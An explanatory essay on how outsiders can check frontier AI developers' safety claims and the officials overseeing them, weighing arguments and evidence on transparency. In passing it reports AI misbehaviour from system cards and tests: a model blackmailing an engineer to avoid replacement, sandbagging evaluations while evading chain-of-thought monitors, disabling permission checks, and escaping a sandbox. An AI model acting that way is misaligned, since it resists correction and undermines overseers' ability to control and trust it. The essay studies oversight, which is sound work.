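# Public scrutiny of frontier AI developers and of the officials who oversee them

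## Developers, overseers and the claims that need checking

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. US state laws define frontier models as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and they put heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers make claims about what their models can do, how risky they are and whether the safeguards work. Overseers are the officials and public bodies that test, regulate, restrict or investigate developers. Public scrutiny means that outsiders, including journalists, academics, legislators, courts and ordinary readers, compare what companies and officials say with the evidence they can get.

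On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (the lower level, CB-1), but could not substitute for the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one (the higher level, CB-2). Anthropic holds the judgement "with some uncertainty", and it kept the same biological safeguards as on the previous general-release model.

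Who could know whether that is true?

### Who holds which information

Anthropic knows far more about its model than anyone else does. It ran most of the tests in-house and has the raw results of every test it ran, along with the model's weights, the training data, the logs and a version without any safeguards. Outsiders would need the logs to recompute some of the figures Anthropic reports. For example, it reports that its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

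But the developer doesn't know everything either. CB-2 is a claim about what a weapons programme could achieve with the model's help. No one is going to test that directly, so Anthropic uses proxies. Its automated tests for CB-2 cover the design of RNA sequences and predictions about the protein shell of AAV, a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Someone then has to judge what the scores imply about a new pathogen.

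The models are also getting harder to monitor. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, citing a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before answering and that automated monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without getting caught. OpenAI fairly points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. Still, to the extent that the flags come from monitors reading the chain of thought, a lower count is weaker evidence of good alignment than it used to be.

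Employees have some of the information needed to check a developer's claims. Someone who worked on the biology tests may know whether the result was close, whether a colleague objected, or whether the work was cut short to meet the launch date. The developer doesn't have to include any of this in a system card, and employees who talk about it may be risking their jobs.

Outside evaluators see what the developer gives them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic reports that the findings fit its own assessment. That is useful, but it has no bearing on the weapons claim. Outside testing has also found problems. One partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed test environment) and read files outside it, an incident that Anthropic rated as low severity. The weakness of this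 arrangement is that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in a November 2026 story, which La Nación published in full as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

Government testers may know things that no private company does, because some information about how weapons work is classified. They do not share most of what they find.

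The public gets a system card of more than 200 pages and a redacted risk report. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the card for an earlier Anthropic model had rewritten the CB-2 threshold. It used to cover a model that could significantly help threat actors in general, but now covers only one that can functionally substitute for scarce, world-class expertise. Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the card but as a revision in the policy itself. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and on the wording he seems right, because a model can help a great deal without replacing a top virologist. A reader therefore learns less from "falls short of CB-2" than under the old text. Mowshowitz could work this out from the published documents, but he could not establish from them whether the model actually falls short.

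### The documents

CB-2 comes from a safety framework, a developer's published plan that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports that model's tests, risks and safeguards. Cards change after release, so anyone quoting one should keep a dated copy. OpenAI (2026) added a note about updated alignment evaluations to its Astra card on 22 September and a new appendix on a line of always-on agents a week later, according to the card's changelog.

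An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Incidents can change the claims in the other documents. In late July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from the company's most capable general-access model as very low. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating to low for catastrophic risk from misalignment, citing recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

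An audit report contains an outside examiner's findings on whether the developer complied with its framework or the law. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

Developers first wrote most of these documents because they had promised to. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House to test models before release, with outside help, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's legislature then tried to turn similar promises into law with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024,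 objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their actual use was. A year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding law that mainly requires developers to publish information. It took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

The US federal government still relies on voluntary commitments from AI developers. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the AP story in La Nación. Congress may act after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would expand incident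 reporting and add audits where AI systems help to build their successors.

### What each overseer may do

The main thing to ask about an overseer is whether it can make a developer do anything.

The US government's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It appears in most of the literature as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department explains, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tools as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological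 or chemical weapons. The agreements allow it to test models before release. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and the government has since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The centre also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Because it both tests the industry's products and defends the industry abroad, it is worth watching for regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees.

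The centre is also tiny, with a government allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff recently began reporting informally to the White House, a claim that appears in the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. The claim about reporting to the White House rests on two anonymous sources, so it warrants some caution. The halt in publication is much easier to confirm, and Congress has been asking about it since August.

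The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government's science and technology department, is better funded and staffed, but it too has no statutory right to access models. It tests what developers agree to show it. Anthropic names it as an outside cybersecurity tester for Claude Opus 5.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, appears to continue the voluntary approach. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the substantial measures the order does set up, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a window for government review before release.

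Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce, the overseer with the most power to stop an American release, required a licence anyway, under export law. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one named company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. No earlier US action had extended export controls to AI models in this way. Whether the law allows this is open to doubt. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department has itself said that potential access to a controlled item is not a "release" of it, yet the letter targeted the models themselves and named no particular controlled output. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions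 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, adds that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October, so outsiders could not say which models it covered.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a developer to restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is little record of their use to judge them by.

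California splits the work between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services, which handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks that developers see in their internal use of models. It cannot punish anyone, but the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York has created a dedicated body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), to implement the RAISE Act and keep a register of large developers. Penalties in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the trade news site The Paypers. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. A spokesperson would not explain how the state would pursue a company that failed to register.

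These fines are small for the companies involved. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the New York law covers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. If the state laws change companies' behaviour, embarrassment will probably be a bigger reason than fines, and companies will be embarrassed only if people notice their violations.

### What people mean by transparency

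People use "transparency" to mean at least three different things, which causes a lot of confusion. The first is a disclosure duty, a legal requirement that a company publish specified information. The second is the freedom to criticise a company, which the company can take away by contract, for example with a non-disparagement clause that bars a departing employee from criticising it. The third is protection from retaliation, which usually covers only reports made to certain recipients on certain grounds.

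In the case of the weapons claim, a disclosure duty can oblige Anthropic to publish its judgement. Freedom to criticise lets Mowshowitz call the new threshold a weakening, and lets a former employee agree with him in public. Whistleblower protection matters to a current employee who thinks the test results looked worse than the card suggests and wants to tell the Attorney General. A legislature can provide any of these without the others. According to Tam, Connecticut has chosen internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, a narrower approach than California's. A company could also publish hundreds of pages and still require its staff to stay silent.

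Who gets the information matters just as much. The detailed results of a biology test might show a would-be attacker where the model is most useful, which makes them an information hazard (true information whose publication would help someone cause harm). An auditor under a duty of confidence can read them. A regulator may need the conclusion and enough of the reasoning to challenge it. The public can do without the details, but it needs to know that somebody competent and independent has read them, and whether that person agreed with the company. Checking a developer's claim that it has been transparent about a risk therefore includes asking who received the information.

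Car safety in the United States mostly avoids this problem. The AP story in La Nación makes the comparison, noting that federal researchers crash the cars themselves, share the data with the public and set national standards. Publishing crash test results doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Some AI test results are just as harmless to publish, but others plainly are not, and both developers and officials have their own reasons to say that publishing a result would be harmful.

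## Arguments and evidence for and against public scrutiny

Anyone who holds information about a frontier model can find a reason to keep it private, and some of those reasons are good. Philosophers and economists have argued for more than two centuries about when secrecy is justified, but they were mostly thinking of parliaments, churches and central banks. Their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a company that tests whether its own product would help a bioterrorist.

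### Why publicity might help

The best-known argument for public scrutiny comes from chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that everyone makes mistakes, even when they feel certain, and that people discover their mistakes mainly by hearing from those who disagree. People who shut out critics therefore lose the chance to learn of their errors, and they have no good grounds for confidence even when they are right. Karl Popper made a similar argument about science in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that match the results of real physicists. Popper denied that this would be science, because nobody but Crusoe had checked the work. He thought objectivity comes from rivals criticizing each other's results, and hardly at all from the fair-mindedness of individual scientists.

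A frontier developer employs many more people than Crusoe did, but they share an employer and a launch date.

The argument is weakest in its premise about critics. Mill wrote about religion and politics, which anyone could debate without equipment, but an outsider can't usefully disagree about a biology test whose results she has never seen. Mowshowitz, for this reason, could criticise Anthropic's CB-2 threshold but couldn't check the company's verdict. So Mill and Popper give a reason to publish what critics need, such as thresholds, methods and scores, but not to publish longer reports for their own sake. A developer could also reply that a panel of experts under a duty of confidence would catch the same errors. The panel would probably catch some, but the developer would be choosing its own critics, which Popper's physicists can't do.

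Jeremy Bentham valued publicity as a check on temptation more than on error. In "Of Publicity", a chapter of the *Political Tactics* that he wrote around the time of the French Revolution, he argued that power tempts people to misuse it, and that they resist better when others will find out and can punish them. He concluded that assemblies should do their business in the open. Publicity no longer restrains people if the public learns of a broken promise but can do nothing about it. Because the fines in US state AI laws are small, most of the punishment is left to customers, staff, investors and legislators. Bentham would have suspended publicity where it helped an enemy (roughly what is now called an information hazard), needlessly hurt the innocent, or punished the guilty too harshly.

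George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is a reason to scrutinise officials as well as developers. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies and cost each voter pennies, so the companies have far more reason to follow the issue and lobby. If secrecy helps companies get such rules, publicity should make them harder to get. But the same reasoning limits the effect, because voters who had no reason to seek out a regulator's documents won't read them once they are freely available. Publicity has to work through people who do have a reason to read them, such as reporters, rival companies, campaign groups and opposition politicians.

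Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people allege capture far too easily. They ask an accuser to say what the public interest required, to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and to show that the industry intended and worked for this shift. An accuser can't do this without records. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The federal testing centre's double role, as tester and defender of the industry, raises the opposite suspicion. Because so little is written down, outsiders can't establish either charge and honest officials can't clear their names.

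In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every corner. Only the police can watch the footage in the first city, while any citizen in the second can view any camera, including those inside the police station. Brin argues that surveillance will become cheap whatever the law says, and that a ban mostly stops the weak from using it. He concludes that people are safer if they can watch those who watch them. On this view, a developer that monitors its users should expect outsiders to examine it, an official who demands a company's test results should have to show how she used them, and a campaign group that attacks both should disclose who funds it.

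The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that mutual openness doesn't make unequal parties equal. A police officer who learns a citizen's name can do much more with it than the citizen can do with the officer's. Schneier seems right, and the natural fix is to expect more openness from the stronger party. Brin's principle would then require a lot of openness from companies and agencies but little from their junior researchers.

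### Why it might backfire

Anthropic published first about blackmail by its model, and it drew the headlines for behavior that its rivals' models shared. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. TechCrunch's headline was that the new model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and outlets around the world ran similar stories. A month later, Anthropic published a follow-up on sixteen models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's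 Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time.

The argument against openness is that a company that publishes bad news looks worse than a rival that ran no test or kept its results quiet. Because companies care how they look, on this argument they will become less candid, and the most open companies will have learned the most about how candour hurts their reputation.

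Economists have a reply, the theory of "unraveling", which Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, trace to work published in 1981. If readers treat silence as bad news, the best company discloses to set itself apart, then the second best does the same, and so on until only the worst stays silent. But the theory requires that anyone can verify the information at no cost. Readers of system cards are far from able to do this, and often don't know which tests the silent company ran, let alone the results.

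The better reply is to require all developers to run and publish comparable tests, so that candid companies no longer stand out. This would reduce the penalty for publishing, but a law that only required companies to publish their results would give them a new reason not to look for problems. The blackmail coverage doesn't seem to have stopped Anthropic from disclosing problems, since it later reported the sandbox incident with Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic markets itself on safety, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how other companies would react.

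Officials and engineers who expect their discussions to be published may also say what sounds good and have the real argument off the record, which would make the record less informative. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, making this case to a House committee in 1993. He feared that if members' half-formed ideas became public, the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". One answer is to publish records that are hard to embellish, such as test scores and incident logs, and to delay publishing discussions. Congress got the disclosure it wanted from the Federal Reserve, which later became the best test of Greenspan's prediction.

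The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency removes only secrecy. People who can't assess a mass of published material can't tell which parts are misleading, so publishing more may confuse them further without helping them decide whom to trust. For example, few readers of system cards can judge the proxy tests behind a claim like the one about CB-2.

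Bentham had already answered a version of this objection. He divided the public into the many who pay no attention to politics, those who borrow their opinions from others, and the few who judge for themselves. He argued that publicity informs the few, which improves the opinions that others borrow from them. That holds up fairly well for the text of a policy, which one blogger can read closely on behalf of thousands. It fails for raw test results that no competent outsider sees. O'Neill wanted informed and independent people to judge, so her objection is best read as a demand that someone competent assess the card on the reader's behalf.

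Another worry is that a disclosure law will crowd out a stronger one. Legislators have limited time and appetite for regulating AI. A law that only requires companies to describe their precautions leaves them free to take very few. If the public feels protected anyway, it will push less for binding limits.

California gives this argument some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, calls the bill "light-touch" and contrasts it with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 set no standard for a developer's safety plan and required only that the developer explain whether and how it manages the risk. The committee's amendments would have made developers say whether they could shut a model down, but would not have required them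 to be able to, as SB 1047 did.

Defenders of the lighter approach can reasonably argue that disclosure helps collect the evidence regulators need. Newsom's veto message asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems are heading. The International AI Safety Report, which the committee quotes, says that early measures may turn out to be useless, but that waiting may make the harm impossible to prevent. Disclosure imposes little burden in the meantime. It also gives a regulator something to enforce, since the bill prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't appear to have reduced the willingness to regulate further, since Illinois went on to add independent audits. Still, a ban on false statements doesn't stop a company that truthfully announces a reckless plan, and publishing the plan isn't a substitute for stopping it if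 the harm would be irreversible.

### Officials and the privacy of advice

The case for scrutiny looks stronger for officials than for companies in one respect. A customer who distrusts OpenAI can go elsewhere, but Anthropic and the foreign nationals on its staff couldn't when the Commerce Department sent its licence letter in June. Officials also act in the public's name and spend its money.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, quotes the legal scholar Russell Stevenson, who wrote that American courts and legislators treat even the largest corporations as private and let them keep their secrets unless someone gives a particular reason for disclosure. There is such a reason in the case of frontier AI developers, because their products could harm people who never bought or used them.

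But officials need frank advice, and advisers who expect their words to be published may hold back. The US Supreme Court accepted this when it recognised executive privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), writing that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The Court still ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes.

Prat, an economist, works out when publicity makes advice worse. He distinguishes between seeing an expert's decision and seeing its results. In his model, he shows that experts who care about their reputations can make worse decisions when the public sees the decisions themselves.

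His worked example can be recast for AI testing. An evaluator must say whether a model has a hidden flaw, and half of all models do. Half of all evaluators are good, but nobody knows which, including the evaluators themselves. A good evaluator's tests always reveal a flaw when there is one, but give random results on a model without one. A bad evaluator's tests give random results on every model. Each evaluator wants only to be thought a good one.

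Suppose the public sees an evaluator's verdict on a model and later learns whether the model was flawed. If evaluators reported honestly, a verdict of "flawed" on a flawed model would raise the public's estimate of the chance that she is a good evaluator from 1/2 to 2/3. A verdict of "clean" on a flawed model would cut it to zero, because a good evaluator never misses a flaw. On a clean model, either verdict would leave it at 1/2. Saying "flawed" therefore never makes her look worse than saying "clean" and sometimes makes her look better, so she says "flawed" whatever her tests show. She is right half the time, and the public learns nothing about her.

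Now suppose the public learns only whether she was right. If she was, the chance that she is good rises to 3/5, and if she wasn't, it falls to 2/5. She now wants to be right, so she follows her tests. She is right 5/8 of the time, and the public also learns something about her ability.

Prat finds that the public loses by watching the decision only when one test result reflects much better on the expert than the other. When the two results reflect about equally well on her, watching doesn't harm her decisions and helps people judge her. He also finds that fear of failure keeps experts honest, so the easier it is to observe results, the more of the decision-making the public can safely watch. He thinks this fits a common practice. More than thirty countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while a decision is under way, and Sweden releases the working papers only after officials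 have carried out the decision.

It is hard for the public to judge AI safety tests by their results. If nobody uses a model to build a weapon in its first year, the public learns almost nothing about whether the tests were any good. Evaluators could partly fix this by recording predictions that could soon be proved wrong, such as how many hours a safeguard will hold up against paid attackers. People could then judge evaluators by how accurate their predictions were, and not just by how alarming or reassuring they sound.

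Even judging experts by results can hurt the public when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. If an official approves a model that she thinks has a 10% chance of enabling a disaster, she will most likely turn out to have been right. An official who wants a good record will therefore approve it, although a 10% chance of disaster is an excellent reason to wait. Anyone who reviews the decision later should ask whether it was sensible given what she knew at the time, so she needs to have written that down.

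Prat's model leaves out bribery, laziness and industry pressure, which are the problems Bentham and Stigler worried about. It also doesn't fit legally binding orders, since a company can't obey or challenge an order it hasn't seen. The model applies best to advice, such as a staff member's memo or an evaluator's first draft. So there is a reasonable case for letting officials argue in private before a decision, but a weak one for hiding the decision, its legal basis or the evidence behind it afterwards.

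### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Representative Henry Gonzalez, Fed chair Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish future ones too, after a five-year delay. Since most members had no warning, the change works as a natural experiment on the effects of publication.

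Hansen and colleagues studied meetings from the four years before and the four years after the change, following the 19 members serving when it happened. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a topic model, a program that sorts text into themes based on which words occur together. They also separated each meeting's review of the economy, in which members present prepared work, from its debate on interest rates, in which members react to the chairman's proposal.

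Before the change, the average member made 6.3 statements in the rate debate. Afterward, members made about one fewer, asked fewer questions, spoke for longer and used more figures. That seems to fit what Greenspan feared, but the economy was changing at the same time, and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly. So the economists compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build.

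Newcomers prepared harder for the economic review. Compared with colleagues who had twenty more years at the Fed, they increased their use of numbers there by about half of the earlier average and covered a wider range of topics. But they became more timid in the rate debate, where they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and were less likely to express disagreement with Greenspan. These patterns didn't appear when the economists repeated the test with a made-up change in October 1990.

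Both sides of the old argument were right, so the remaining question is which effect was larger. Hansen, McMahon and Prat borrowed an idea from how search engines rank web pages to measure whose topics other members later took up. They found that newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, and conclude that the gain in discipline appears to outweigh the loss of candour. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for their other findings, because someone who arrives with plenty of statistics may steer a conversation without improving it, and the study doesn't test whether the committee set interest rates any better.

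The Fed's policy committee follows a policy close to a federal open-meetings law, which makes it hard for all its members to settle decisions before a meeting, though Greenspan did visit some of them one by one. No law stops a frontier developer's executives from agreeing on a launch by phone and then holding a meeting just to produce a transcript. The Fed's experience is therefore a fair argument for delayed publication at public bodies that must meet formally, but it gives little reason to publish a company's internal debates online.

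### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county board voted to require restaurants to display a letter grade from their health inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been checking these restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

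In a 2003 study, Jin and Leslie combined inspection records, tax data on restaurant revenue and hospital admissions across California. They found that after hygiene grading began, inspection scores rose by about 5% and an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Before grading, revenue hadn't responded to hygiene at all. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous, so the most important evidence was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Nearly thirty jurisdictions around the world then adopted restaurant grading.

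*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) undermines the health finding. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to most of the period from 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, and illness was already falling when the grades came in. Investigators had traced much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California counties whose grading policy hadn't changed, they found the same apparent effect there. Once they allowed food-borne and other digestive illnesses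 to follow separate trends in the comparison counties, the effect in Los Angeles shrank to roughly zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that illness declined relative to central and northern California. They concede that the decline is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why illness began to fall years before the rule existed. Ho and colleagues make the stronger case. They didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand.

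Daniel Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the grades were unreliable. Like a restaurant grade, the headline judgement in a system card is only as reliable as the assessment behind it.

The case also gives some support to Mill's view. Officials and commentators cited the 20% figure in about three-fifths of the local debates over grading that Ho and colleagues identified, and nobody rechecked it for nearly fifteen years. Ho's team noticed the problem while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, when the numbers didn't fit. They were able to find the error because they obtained the hospital records, which are hard to get. Outsiders with only the published article would have had to take the number on trust, as most readers of Anthropic's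 biology results must now.

### Surgeons' report cards

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records on elderly Medicare patients to compare those states with the rest of the country. Publication helped match patients to hospitals that suited them better. But doctors know more about how sick a patient is than any statistical adjustment can capture, so a surgeon can protect her record by turning the riskiest patients away. According to a University of Bristol summary of the paper, hospitals did fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the published rates didn't cover. Overall, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. Dranove and colleagues limit this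 conclusion to the short run, and surgeons may have adapted later.

Frontier developers have more room to game public results than surgeons did. A surgeon can choose patients but can't change what counts as a death, whereas a developer chooses its tests, decides how hard to push the model in them, and sets the threshold for danger. If a law requires a report only when a model goes on sale, a developer can also avoid reporting its riskiest model by keeping it for internal use, much as the hospitals moved patients to treatments that nobody was counting. Public results are still worth keeping, but somebody other than the developer should have a say in what gets tested, and the duty to report should depend on a model's risk, even if only the company uses it.

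### When disclosure changes behaviour

Ho and colleagues describe the wider evidence on mandatory disclosure as mixed. Nursing home ratings shifted patients only slightly towards better homes. School grades affected local house prices at first, but the effect weakened as people saw how much the grades varied from year to year.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer an explanation for such differences in *Full Disclosure* (2007). People must come across the information when they are about to choose, understand it, and care enough to choose differently. The company must then notice that their choices have changed and find it worthwhile to improve. If any of these steps fails, disclosure does not lead to improvement. Restaurant hygiene grades were their model case, because diners see the grade at the door. The best evidence that these grades made people healthier has not held up, but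 later work supports the steps from information to choice. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that got the warning were less likely to get another.

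Public scrutiny of the gravest AI risks does not lead customers to press developers for safer products. A diner who avoids a dirty kitchen protects her own health, but someone who chooses a chatbot that would be less useful to a terrorist gains nothing personally, because the harm would fall mostly on strangers. She might reasonably prefer a model that refuses fewer questions.

Some other readers do have a stake. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems cares whether the agent breaks out of its sandbox, and insurers would care if they had to pay for the damage. Engineers with several job offers can avoid a developer they think is reckless, and legislators can change the law. These readers can use longer and more technical documents than a diner can, but they need results they can compare across companies. One inspectorate graded all Los Angeles restaurants on the same scale, whereas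 each frontier developer largely decides how it is tested. Until that changes, publication will probably improve developers' behaviour most where a regulator, an insurer or a large customer has decided in advance how it will respond to a bad result.

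## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

It is better to decide what to withhold one piece of information at a time, though people tend to argue about whole documents. If a company says its biology report is too dangerous to publish and critics say the public has a right to it, both may be correct about different paragraphs.

The developer can publish a piece of information, file it confidentially with a government body, show it only to an outside evaluator, or withhold it from everyone outside the company. Four questions help with the choice:

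1. Who could act on it? This includes people who would use it to cause harm and people who would use it to check the developer.
2. How much harm would publication add to what is already known? A method that appears in textbooks will stay there whatever the developer does.
3. Would a summary serve? A reader who wants to know whether a model passed a test rarely needs the answer key.
4. Who else should see the full version? If the answer is nobody, the developer is asking the public to take its word, and it should admit that.

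A developer that wants to restrict a result should first arrange who will be allowed to read it, a step people often neglect. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to cut the methods from two papers on laboratory-altered bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The board wanted scientists with a good reason to get the full text, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, which was one reason the board backed full publication of revised papers a month later.

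### Good and bad grounds for secrecy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a "transparency-security trade-off" in which openness helps people hold companies to account, while secrecy keeps knowledge from those who would exploit it. Companies can invoke this trade-off even when secrecy protects nobody.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", distinguished several kinds in a 2011 paper. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can help someone carry out a plan. A general idea can be dangerous without any data. Drawing attention to a known fact can also do harm, because an attacker who can look anything up still has to know what to look up. So "it's already on the internet" is a good argument against withholding a single textbook fact, but a poor one against withholding a developer's selection of the ten most useful papers. Hazard is a valid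 reason to withhold information when the developer can say what kind of person the information would help and which step it would make easier. Companies abuse this reason when they use it to withhold conclusions as well as details, since the news that a model failed a biology safety test, for example, helps almost nobody build a weapon.

Model security covers the weights and the safeguards. A developer has good reason to hide the layout of its defences and any jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that still works, but much less reason to hide how strong its defences are supposed to be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, describes one level of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.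 A developer that announced it could keep out such a team would tell thieves nothing useful. Announcing that it couldn't might attract them, so the developer should tell the regulator first and give a date for the fix. Keeping the weakness confidential with no plan to fix it would be an abuse.

Information is a trade secret if rivals don't have it and would gain from having it. Training methods and data mixtures often qualify, and a company that had to publish them would have less reason to spend money developing them. Bad safety results are different, as a case described by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) in *STREAM (ChemBio)* shows. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Publishing the data wouldn't have helped rivals copy the drug, and although it might have helped them take Merck's customers, those customers would have benefited.

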